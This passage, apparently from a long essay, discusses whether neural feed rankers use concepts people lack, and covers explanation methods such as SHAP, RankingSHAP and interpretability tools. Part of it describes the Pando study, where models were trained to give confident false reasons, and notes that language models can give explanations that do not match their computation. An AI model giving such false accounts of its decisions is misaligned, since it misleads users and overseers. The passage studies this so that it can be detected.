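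Esposito (2022) also writes that no combination of human minds could reproduce these processes, much less understand them. This sounds like a claim of untranslatability, although she thinks algorithms could still offer explanations people can use. Her evidence is mostly about how designers work and how much data the systems process, and it supports only the claim about method.

### Abstraction without a common measure

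In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi (2021) disagrees with Esposito and argues that deep learning does abstract, in its own way. One of her examples is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. In another, a person might recognise a handwritten zero because it resembles an upright oval, whereas a network learns from thousands of scans to detect patterns of darker and lighter pixels. Fazi says a human would not and could not have abstracted the network's representations.

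She calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable. In Greek mathematics, two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both, as with the side and the diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each applied the word to successive scientific theories that lack a shared vocabulary. Fazi's argument for applying it to machines has roughly this form:

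1. To communicate an abstraction, both sides need some experience in common.
2. People and computing machines have no such experience in common.
3. So a machine's abstractions cannot be directly translated for people.

The first premise is plausible for a conversation, but an engineer can study Phoenix without conversing with it. Without knowing what it is like to be a bee, biologists used cameras and experiments to discover that many flowers have ultraviolet markings, which bees can see and people can't. Fazi's argument gives a reason not to expect a network to report its workings in human terms, but it doesn't show that people can't discover them.

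The handwriting example also compares different stages of the process. An image reaches the network as pixels, much as it reaches a person as light on the retina, and people don't recognise a zero by thinking about their retinas. Matteo Pasquinelli, in an essay for Glass Bead, describes how networks combine relations between pixels into edges, lines and curves, all of which people have words for.

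Fazi herself mentions Kuhn's distinction between translating a term, which requires an equivalent in one's own language, and interpreting it, which only requires making it intelligible. This distinction weakens the case for untranslatability. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, but historians have learned what the word meant. The people who lacked the concept of density were in the same position. Incommensurability in Kuhn's sense therefore supports only the claim about missing concepts.

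Fazi wants a more radical version of the idea than Kuhn's, but it is hard to tell how radical. She writes that no adequate human representations of these procedures exist "at present", which is a claim about missing concepts. Her last sentence raises the possibility that human representation "never existed in the first place", which would mean the procedures are untranslatable. She presents this as a possible risk in research on explanation, not as something she has proved.

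Her evidence better supports a difference in method. She uses Leo Breiman's contrast between statisticians, who try to open nature's black box by modeling how it produces the data, and machine-learning researchers, who mainly want accurate predictions. The machine-learning researchers build a second black box that gives similar answers, and its workings don't need to resemble anything a person would think.

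*How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain* (Pavone and Plebe, 2021) defends Fazi's thesis by comparing brains with artificial networks. Brains conduct electricity with ions, while computers use metals and semiconductors. Mammals have hundreds of types of neuron, and a single neuron can have anywhere from about 500 or fewer inputs to well over 200,000. But even large physical differences don't rule out the same computation, since a mechanical adding machine and an electronic one differ in almost every part and still add the same numbers. Pavone and Plebe accept that brains and computers may both be computing in a broad sense, and they call "incommensurable" a problematic term because it has several meanings.

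### Wider ideas of cognition and thought

Part of the disagreement is over words, since a system could count as cognitive under one definition but not count as thinking under another. In *Introduction*, Fazi (2021) notes that scientists mostly use "cognition" for mental activity that leads to knowledge or processes information, that "reason" usually means drawing logical inferences, and that "thought" is much looser than either.

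The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2017), in *Unthought*, gives an especially broad definition of cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning" (quoted in Electronic Book Review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*). She reserves "thinking" for high-level reasoning, often in language. Cognition in her sense doesn't require consciousness, and it occurs in plants, single-celled organisms, many technical systems, and much of what happens in a person without their awareness.

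Fazi draws the important boundary between people and machines, whereas Hayles puts conscious thinking on one side and algorithms, bacteria and most of what the human brain does on the other. Recognising a friend's face without knowing how is also unlike deliberate reasoning. Hayles's view therefore gives some support to a difference in method between algorithms and conscious reasoning, but it doesn't imply that machines have concepts that people lack.

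Whether Phoenix satisfies her definition depends on what "meaning" requires. Phoenix does process a post in a context, the user's history. A trace of sugar arguably has meaning for a bacterium because the bacterium needs food. Phoenix has nothing comparable at stake if it overestimates the chance of a like, though X may have a good deal at stake. Someone who thinks meaning requires needs will deny that Phoenix is cognitive, while someone who thinks a training objective is enough will say that it is.

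Esposito (2017) disputes Hayles's related idea that people and digital machines form hybrids. She argues that algorithms are useful because they process human behaviour in their own way, so their success depends on differing from people rather than merging with them.

The philosopher Luciana Parisi (2015) argues in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* that algorithms are the basis of a new mode of thought, and that computation contains something no mechanical rule can capture. She therefore thinks it is no longer sufficient to criticize computers for reducing thought to mechanical operations, as critics of technology have often done. A problem is incomputable if no program can solve every case of it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found that any given program can work out only a limited number of digits of the probability that a randomly chosen program will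 eventually stop. Parisi takes from Chaitin that randomness and incomputability are conditions of computation itself, and so cannot simply be the opposite of reason.

In *Interactive Computation and Artificial Epistemologies*, Parisi (2021) asks what algorithmic thought is. According to Fazi's introduction, her answer draws on ludics, the logician Jean-Yves Girard's approach to logic as an interaction between rules. On this view, algorithms take part in making meaning, whereas the older view is that they merely carry out instructions. Parisi hopes this can unsettle the assumption that only living beings think, along with the racial and gender categories she finds built into ideas of the human.

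This does little to explain why a particular ranking is hard to follow. Phoenix scores a post with a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes, so the scoring involves nothing incomputable. It may still be a good reply to people who find computation too rigid to count as thought.

Chaitin's definition of randomness does not show that a trained model is untranslatable. In his sense, a string of digits is random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. A trained model may be random in this way, so that no full account of it could be shorter than the model itself, but that would only make it complicated. A record of a million coin tosses has no short description either, yet everyone understands what it records. Chaitin also showed that, beyond a certain length, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular string is random, so nobody could prove that Phoenix is.

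### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence for missing concepts comes from image recognition. Researchers had long known that changes to a photograph too small for people to see can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) tested whether these mistakes are just glitches.

Researchers took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they chose a category at random, altered the image slightly so that a neural network assigned it to that category, and made that category its new label. To a person, many of the new labels were plainly wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. The researchers then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from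 guessing. Since the new labels had nothing to do with what people could see, the network must have learned from patterns invisible to them, and the patterns it learned for "cat" must also occur in real photographs of cats.

Later work weakens the case that these invisible patterns are a separate set of machine concepts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that they are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. They may therefore be a shortcut that suits one kind of training. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people compared subtly altered images, choosing, for example, which of two looked more like a cat. Their choices leaned the same way as the network's, so people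 are slightly sensitive to some of these patterns without knowing it.

These results support a modest version of the missing-concepts idea, that networks can use regularities people don't notice and have no names for. But the researchers could isolate these regularities and measure how useful they are, which is a good part of understanding them.

### Concepts that people can learn

Games test untranslatability more directly, because players can try to learn what a machine has discovered. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and human players could not understand its 37th move in one game. According to Esposito (2022), they later returned to the move, decided it was brilliant and used it to rethink their strategies. She credits Lee's own move 78, in the one game he won, to this kind of learning.

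This shows that people can benefit from a machine's discoveries. It is weaker evidence that they understood those discoveries, since the players may have found their own reasons for a move that the network had selected in some other way, which is what Esposito thinks happened.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal numbers for concepts, in the form of directions that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Then they gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than they had before seeing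 the moves.

The grandmasters' success in learning AlphaZero's concepts counts against untranslatability, if that means people can never learn what a self-taught machine has discovered. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so its concepts were about as independent of people as they could be. The grandmasters learned them from examples rather than definitions, as an apprentice might. This is interpretation in Kuhn's sense, even though nobody supplied a translation.

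The experiment had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. More importantly, the researchers had selected concepts that could be taught to another network, and AlphaZero may contain others that could not. The result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it does not rule out that others are beyond them.

Other researchers compare people and machines by asking both which of three objects is the odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from AI models, covering 1,854 objects. They summarised the answers with 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped objects much as people do. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational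 Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, found a larger gap between people and an image network, which relied more on visual properties and less on what things are. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to name but, on closer comparison, differed substantially from the human ones, so a plausible name can be misleading.

Fazi says that there is no common standard for comparing human and machine abstractions. These studies use such a standard, and the results differ between systems. This is hard to reconcile with incommensurability as a general fact about deep learning, and fits much better with the idea that some models are more like people than others, depending on their training.

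### Is "cognition" the wrong word?

A sceptic may object that calling any of this cognition is anthropomorphic. Fazi replies that some comparison with people is inevitable, though always partial, because human observers have only human terms to start from. We say that an aeroplane flies, for example, although we know that it doesn't fly as a bird does. Hayles avoids the problem by defining cognition as something that isn't specifically human. Esposito largely agrees with the sceptic, at least about the word "intelligence", though she still describes algorithms as "learning" and "deciding".

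Much of the debate would still stand if we said "calculation" throughout, since a calculation could still depend on a quantity nobody has named. Fazi's argument from experience would be weakened more, because it treats the machine as another party to a conversation, with abstractions it might have shared if it had more in common with people. If Phoenix has no experience, it is a function that people have not yet described well, and it has no point of view for them to be cut off from.

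### How much of a ranking is human already

Pasquinelli, in Glass Bead, objects that neural networks remain "too human" to count as an autonomous form of thought. People design the training data and its categories, the method for correcting errors, and the labels for the output. He accepts that a network can find unexpected correlations, but says it finds them within categories people supplied. Esposito (2025) likewise finds human contributions in the training data, tuning and feedback.

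Phoenix learns from what people did and predicts what they will do, so Fazi's possible reply about AlphaGo Zero, that it had no human games to learn from, doesn't apply to rankings. The 0.004 in the earlier example is the probability that a link is copied, which is a human concept. If anything in Phoenix is alien, it is in the steps between the user's history and that number.

A ranking built from human data may still rely on concepts that people don't have. Patterns in the behaviour of millions of people may correspond to nothing that any of them had in mind, just as a table of deaths by age and district doesn't represent how anyone in it thought about dying. So Pasquinelli's objection defeats only the idea that a ranking is independent of people.

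### Strange or merely complicated

Incommensurability is also easy to confuse with complexity. Rotterdam's fraud model used age, language and family circumstances, all of which have names, but it was still very hard to follow because it applied thousands of tests to them. A model can therefore be opaque even when its concepts are familiar, so the opacity of Phoenix is not evidence that its concepts are alien. Fazi anticipates part of this objection by saying, much as Creel does, that carrying out a network's whole calculation would hardly count as understanding it, but the same is true of Rotterdam's decision trees.

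A rough test can distinguish a model that is merely complicated from one that relies on a concept people lack. Someone could write a short account of how the model ranks things, using only existing concepts, and then keep adding to it. If the model is merely complicated, each addition should make the account match a few more of the model's outputs. If the model relies on a missing concept, the account will keep running into exceptions until someone finds that concept, and then many of them should disappear at once, as they did with density. No test of this kind could establish that a model is untranslatable, because the next concept someone tries might always work.

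X could run such a test on Phoenix, but outsiders can't without the model's parameters.

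## Can a ranking be explained after the fact?

People who can't read a model can still learn about it by changing its inputs and watching its outputs, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's fraud model. Several automatic methods work in much the same way. They produce post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method generates afterward, without reading the model itself. Engineers could apply many of these methods to a neural network like Phoenix without understanding any of its parameters. The hard part is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

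### Explaining one score

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one, but only near a single case. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with closer copies counting for more. The fitted sum is called a local surrogate, and its weights serve as the explanation.

The model of viewing time from earlier is small enough to do this by hand. It predicts 10 seconds for a video in the evening, 2 for a video in the morning, and 6 for a text at either time. Here are two possible surrogates for the evening video:

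| Cases the surrogate has to fit | Credit for being a video | Credit for the evening | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| All except the morning text, which differs in both respects | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Each is the best-fitting sum for the cases it covers. The second gets the evening video exactly right but predicts −2 seconds for a morning text. Whether being a video helped therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the engineer chose, and nothing in the model determines that choice.

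Shapley values do not require a neighbourhood. They come from game theory, where they divide winnings among cooperating players. For example, if v is the amount that a group of players wins, two players A and B might have v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2 and v(A,B) = 10. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in v when they join.

| | A's credit | B's credit |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
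| B joins first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Average | **6** | **4** |

A receives 6 and B receives 4, which adds up to the 10 they won together. With m players, the value of player i is

φ_i = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

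When the method explains a model, the players are features, and a feature that hasn't joined yet is set to a baseline value. If the baseline for the evening video is a morning text, the video's contribution is −4 or +4 seconds depending on the order, as before. It therefore averages 0, and the evening is credited with all 4 seconds of the difference. If the baseline is an evening text, the video is credited with all 4 seconds and the evening with none. The choice of baseline is thus part of the explanation, though people often leave it out when they report the result.

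Exact Shapley values also take a great deal of computation. Phoenix has no list of named inputs, so an engineer might treat each post in the user's history as a player. A history of 128 posts has about 3 × 10³⁸ subsets. SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values from a sample of these subsets.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result, usually the smallest such change. For example, if the evening video had been a text, the prediction would have been 6 seconds. This is easy to check by running the model again. It is true even though the video's Shapley value was 0 with the first baseline, because a Shapley value averages over many changes and a counterfactual describes only one. A result usually has several counterfactuals, and some are useless to the person concerned, such as being ten years younger.

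### Why explaining a score does not explain an order

Suppose a feed scores three posts by adding up three features:

| Post | Match with the user's interests | Freshness | In the user's language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for A's score are the numbers in its row, and language is by far the largest. These values correctly explain A's score of 17 but not why A ranks first, because every post gets the same 10 points for language. Without those points, the scores would be 7, 6 and 2, and the order would be the same. A beats B because it scores 2 points higher on interests and only 1 point lower on freshness.

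Language would affect the order if one of the candidates were in a language the user can't read. A feature's effect on the order therefore depends on the other items in the list, so an explanation has to compare items.

In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) demonstrated the problem with an invented hiring model. Because they had written its rules, they knew roughly what a good explanation should look like. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and normalised grades, then multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the minimum requirements for the job. When every candidate in a list met the requirements, the requirements couldn't affect the order. SHAP, applied to the candidates' scores, still rated them as important.

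### Explanations that compare items

RankingSHAP, the method that Heuss and colleagues propose, changes what the players win. To remove a feature, it gives every item in the list the same value for that feature, so that the feature can no longer distinguish between them. It ranks the items again and measures how closely the new order agrees with the original. One measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

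tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite orders. The Shapley formula then divides the tau among the features.

In the feed above, matching interests alone would put the posts in the order A, B, C, with a tau of 1. Freshness alone would put B first, then A, then C. Two of the three pairs are still in the original order and one isn't, so the tau is 1/3. With neither feature, all three posts tie and the tau is 0. The Shapley values follow:

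- Interests: the average of 1 (joining first) and 2/3 (joining second), or about 0.83.
- Freshness: the average of 1/3 and 0, or about 0.17.
- Language: 0, because it never changes the order.

In the hiring test, RankingSHAP correctly gave the job requirements a weight close to zero when every candidate met them. Heuss and colleagues also built in a bias by multiplying the scores of graduates from one university by 0.7. When they added a graduate of that university who would otherwise have had the best score, only RankingSHAP, of three methods, gave the university more weight than in an ordinary list.

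But RankingSHAP also gave the university more weight when the candidates came from universities with different grading scales. Using the university is reasonable there, because the grades can't be compared without it. Someone who saw only the attribution would know that the university mattered, but would have to look at the candidates to find out whether its use was unfair.

The same approach can explain other aspects of a list. An engineer can replace tau with the number of places that one document moves, or count only pairs that involve the top ten. Other listwise methods search for a few words to add to the query so that a simple, readable ranker reproduces as many of the complicated ranker's preferences as possible.

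*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) credits each feature for its contribution to NDCG, a measure of list quality that gives most weight to the top positions. The advantage is that a feature gets more credit for deciding first place than for deciding ninetieth. The drawback is that NDCG measures how good an order is. If two pages have the same relevance grade, swapping them leaves NDCG unchanged, so a feature gets no credit for deciding between them. The grades can come from people or, if nobody has graded the pages, from the ranker's own scores. Using those scores brings the method much closer to explaining the order itself.

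The two teams disagree about whether RankingSHAP is a proper Shapley method. Shapley values are the only division of the winnings that meets four conditions:

1. The credits add up to the total.
2. A feature that never changes anything gets nothing.
3. Two features with identical effects get equal credit.
4. A feature that contributes at least as much in one model as in another gets at least as much credit there.

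Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that RankingSHAP breaks all four. Heuss and colleagues say it inherits them, because the ranking model and the tau together form a single function that outputs one number. Heuss and colleagues seem to be right about the method as they define it, and the credits in the example do add up to the tau of 1. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a different calculation, a formula that compares the model's order with a surrogate's order for each subset.

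### How well these explanations reproduce a ranking

Correct explanations are known only for toy models like the one for hiring, so researchers test these methods by checking whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the ranking. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled 250 queries from each of two collections, one of which, MS MARCO, comes from anonymised Bing searches. The features were the words in the queries and documents. For each ranking, they kept the seven words with the largest attributions, scored every document by adding up the attributions of those words it contained, and compared this order with the original. They also showed 30 people sets of five short passages, with bar charts of the attributions, and asked them to put the passages in order.

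These are the tau values for a ranker built on the language model BERT. EXS and RankLIME are adaptations of LIME to rankings.

| Method | Rebuilding a list of 10 | Rebuilding a list of 100 | People ordering 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

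A tau of 0.59 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for a random shuffle. For 100 documents, the best method orders about 70% of pairs correctly. The explanations clearly capture something about the ranker but leave out a good deal.

The user study is weaker evidence for RankSHAP. People did better than chance even with random attributions, presumably because they could read the passages and judge for themselves which ones were important. RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP in the last column is about 8%, although the paper's text gives its lead over the strongest competitor as 19.1%. RankSHAP did better in a second task, where people tried to guess the original query from the attributions. Their guesses had an average similarity to the real query of 0.69 with RankSHAP and 0.58 with RankingSHAP.

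Reproducing the order is also a fairly weak test of an explanation. Seven words might reproduce most of a ranking because they tend to appear in the same documents as whatever the model relies on. Following a ranking requires an account that matches what the model computed, and a high tau doesn't establish that.

### Looking inside the model

Other methods use the numbers inside the model. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller neural network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Its designers hope that each entry will stand for one thing a person can name.

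In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for cycling, cooking and politics were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a post about cooking and politics had the embedding (−1, 0). Now give each subject a detector that multiplies the embedding by that subject's direction, adds up the products, and replaces any negative result with zero:

- Cycling: −1, which becomes 0
- Cooking: 0.5
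- Politics: 0.5

The three detectors identify both subjects correctly, but at half their true strength. I chose the directions here, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn them as it is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from as few active detectors as possible.

Faverjon and colleagues had to decide in advance to look for political leaning in their recommender. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming a subject first, and an engineer can then examine the posts that activate each one. The engineer still has to find a name that fits each direction and check that changing its activation changes the ranking, because the model may represent a subject such as cooking without using it to rank posts.

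Gradient methods and circuit tracing are more direct ways to look for influence. Gradient methods measure how much a very small change in each input would change the output. Relevance patching refines this by using different rules to pass credit back through the network's layers. Circuit tracing follows chains of influence from one internal unit to the next.

### When a model's own account is absent or false

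People can also ask a language model why it made a decision, so a fair test of these tools has to check whether they reveal more than asking does. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow hidden rules. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of ten named fields to decide, for example, whether to buy a car. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, and another third learned to give confident but false reasons that mentioned only fields the rule ignored. The rest were not trained to give reasons.

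For each model, the more powerful GPT-5.1 received ten of its decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down its best guess at the rule. Another language model applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the resulting predictions matched the small model's decisions, with a margin of about two percentage points either way:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
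|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |

When the model's stated reasons were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool. When the reasons were false or absent, relevance patching helped most, adding about four or five points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions. Both did worse than a simple program that was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. That program scored 77.1% when the model had not been trained to give reasons.

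Relevance patching was better at finding the right fields than these percentages suggest. Without training in reasons, it raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure that combines how many of the relevant fields a guess included with how many of the included fields were relevant. But a guess can include the right fields and still get the rule wrong. For rules with four fields, every method scored between 56% and 61%, not much better than a coin toss.

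Zhong and colleagues also found that, in the car-buying models, whether the rule used a field accounted for over half of the variation in the relevance-patching scores. It accounted for about 2% or less of the variation in the various readings from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders could show, for instance, that the text mentioned a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision.

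Pando is only indirect evidence about rankings, because its models gave yes-or-no answers. It also used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma, and an autoencoder trained on the altered models might have found more. In most other ways the task was easier than explaining Phoenix, since every input had a name and the whole rule was short.

### Why the most important feature can change

Even if a method explained one model perfectly, it might give a different answer after retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their theorem is about lists of features in order of importance, not the lists of items that a ranking system produces. They define three properties that people might want such a list to have:

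- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model relies more on the first.
- It is *stable* if the same list applies to every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides between every pair of features, without ties.

No list can be complete, stable and faithful if, for some pair of features, one possible model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. The cycling fan's two equally accurate models are an example, since one uses the author and the other uses the subject. A complete list has to rank one of these features above the other, and a stable list has to rank them the same way for both models. Whichever feature it puts on top, the list is unfaithful to the model that uses the other.

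The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's importance depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold for two correlated features if swapping them would leave the statistical pattern in the data unchanged and the training method has no built-in preference between them. Each feature should then rank higher in half of all training runs. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this. If income predicts missed payments much better than a correlated feature does, every good model may rely more on income. The common summary that no feature ranking works "under collinearity" is therefore a little too strong.

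Three independent researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the theorem. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that any particular dataset satisfies the assumption. For evidence on that, they surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68%. The figure comes from their own preprint, but even half that share would be a good reason to retrain a model before trusting its list of important features.

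Their account of boosted trees explains how the instability arises. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one of them. This removes much of the error that the other feature could have corrected, so later trees use the other feature less. At a correlation of 0.9, the simplest version of their theory predicts that the model will use the feature picked first about 5.3 times as often as the other. In their experiments, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

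In practice, one can either give up stability and explain only the model in use, or give up completeness. For the second option, Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models, averaging the attributions, and reporting a tie where the difference between two features isn't reliable. A lender explaining why its model rejected someone needs the first option, because only that model made the decision. A researcher who wants to know what predicts missed payments in general is better off with the second.

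### What a faithful explanation has to match

Even if we explain only the model in use, we need a way to check that the explanation is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard tests can disagree about which of two explanations is better. One test, *sufficiency*, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the score stays high. Another, *comprehensiveness*, deletes those features and checks whether the score falls.

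Imagine a spam filter that gives an email a score of 0.9. It treats "lottery" as suspicious by itself, and "bank" and "transfer" as suspicious mainly in combination. Two explanations name one word each:

| Explanation | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "lottery" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "bank" | 0.1 | 0.6 |

"Lottery" is the better explanation by the test of sufficiency because it keeps the score higher on its own, but "bank" is better by comprehensiveness because deleting it breaks up the suspicious pair and lowers the score further. A third test, *infidelity*, measures how well the numbers in an attribution predict the change in score, and its results can differ from those of both other tests.

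Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests share one idea of faithfulness but apply it differently. The shared idea is that an explanation is faithful if it describes the model's behaviour accurately. But a bare list of features can be read in more than one way. Listing "lottery" could mean that this word is enough for a high score, or that the score would be much lower without it. Once people settle which they mean, they can choose a suitable test.

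I find this convincing, and it means that whoever provides an explanation should say what it is supposed to mean. The choice of meaning can have real consequences. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling rejected applicants the main reasons for a decision, as US law requires lenders to do. The procedure lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. In an invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

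| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction from correcting only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the record of heavy credit use were wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of those, but the applicant would not know from the letter to check it.

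Ranking the factors by the last column isn't always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so both would get zero. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for such cases. Their framework also covers only tests that compare a model's inputs and outputs, so an explanation could pass every test in it and still describe steps the model never took.

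### Explanation without transparency

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that an explanation doesn't need to describe the steps that produced a result. She starts from how people explain themselves to one another. A colleague who is asked why she turned down a proposal gives reasons that suit the person asking. She doesn't describe her neurons, and she may not know exactly how she reached her decision. The explanation succeeds if the person asking understands enough to respond, object or ask for more.

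Esposito concludes that machines should learn to explain themselves, and that the explanation can come from a different process than the result did, as it does in people. Different users can get different explanations, depending on their needs and knowledge. She criticizes the double standard of demanding that algorithms reveal their inner processes when people only have to give reasons. She also argues that explanations needn't make a system less accurate, because they come after the system has produced its result.

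Part of this is clearly right, because an explanation can be useful without revealing how the model works. The owner of the friend's photograph in X's feed would learn little from a printout of Phoenix's parameters. "The stranger's article came first because the system expected you to copy its link" is much more useful. Counterfactuals can likewise tell an applicant what to change.

A false explanation can meet the same test of success. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the rejection letter gives her short credit history as the reason. She can understand the letter, object to it, and spend two years building up her credit record, after which the model rejects her again. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the results well, and treats that as a separate question. But this applicant's problem was the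 explanation itself. If the purpose of an explanation is to give people some control, as Esposito says, it must at least be true about how the result depends on the inputs. That doesn't require a full account of the machine.

Zhong and colleagues trained models to give false reasons, and the results show that fluent text is no evidence of faithfulness. The false reasons were specific and confident, and they named real but irrelevant fields from the input. After reading them, GPT-5.1 mentioned the irrelevant fields in its guesses significantly more often than chance. Because the models were trained to mislead, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary language models give false reasons. But Zhong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even without such training, language models can give fluent reasons that don't reflect the computation behind their outputs.

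The same problem arises when a language model ranks things and then explains its own ranking. Suppose a company asks a model to rank two job applicants, and it puts Ana above Ben "because she has more experience". The model wrote that explanation after the ranking by predicting plausible text, and more experience is a plausible reason whatever decided the order. The model may favour whichever applicant comes first in the prompt. The company can test this by putting Ben's application first and changing nothing else. If Ben now ranks higher, experience didn't decide the order. If Ana still ranks higher, the company can swap the two applicants' years of experience and see whether the order changes. Such tests also partly answer the complaint about a double standard, since a human recruiter can't repeat the original review under the same conditions with only the order of the applications changed.

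## Could a readable model do the same job?

Post hoc methods explain an opaque model without replacing it. Engineers can instead use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read how each feature affects the score. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they should do so wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail or medicine.

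### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first reason is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be a readable copy, and people could use that instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about what causes them. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race as an input to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so ProPublica's model could have fitted the scores even if COMPAS did not use race itself.

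Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" applies to explanations that imitate a model across many cases, but it is a little too strong as a general claim. A counterfactual about one applicant can be exactly true, although it won't show how the model treats the next applicant.

Rudin also argues that a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly as accurate. Rudin limits this claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something meaningful. For example, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a typing error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three.

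Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

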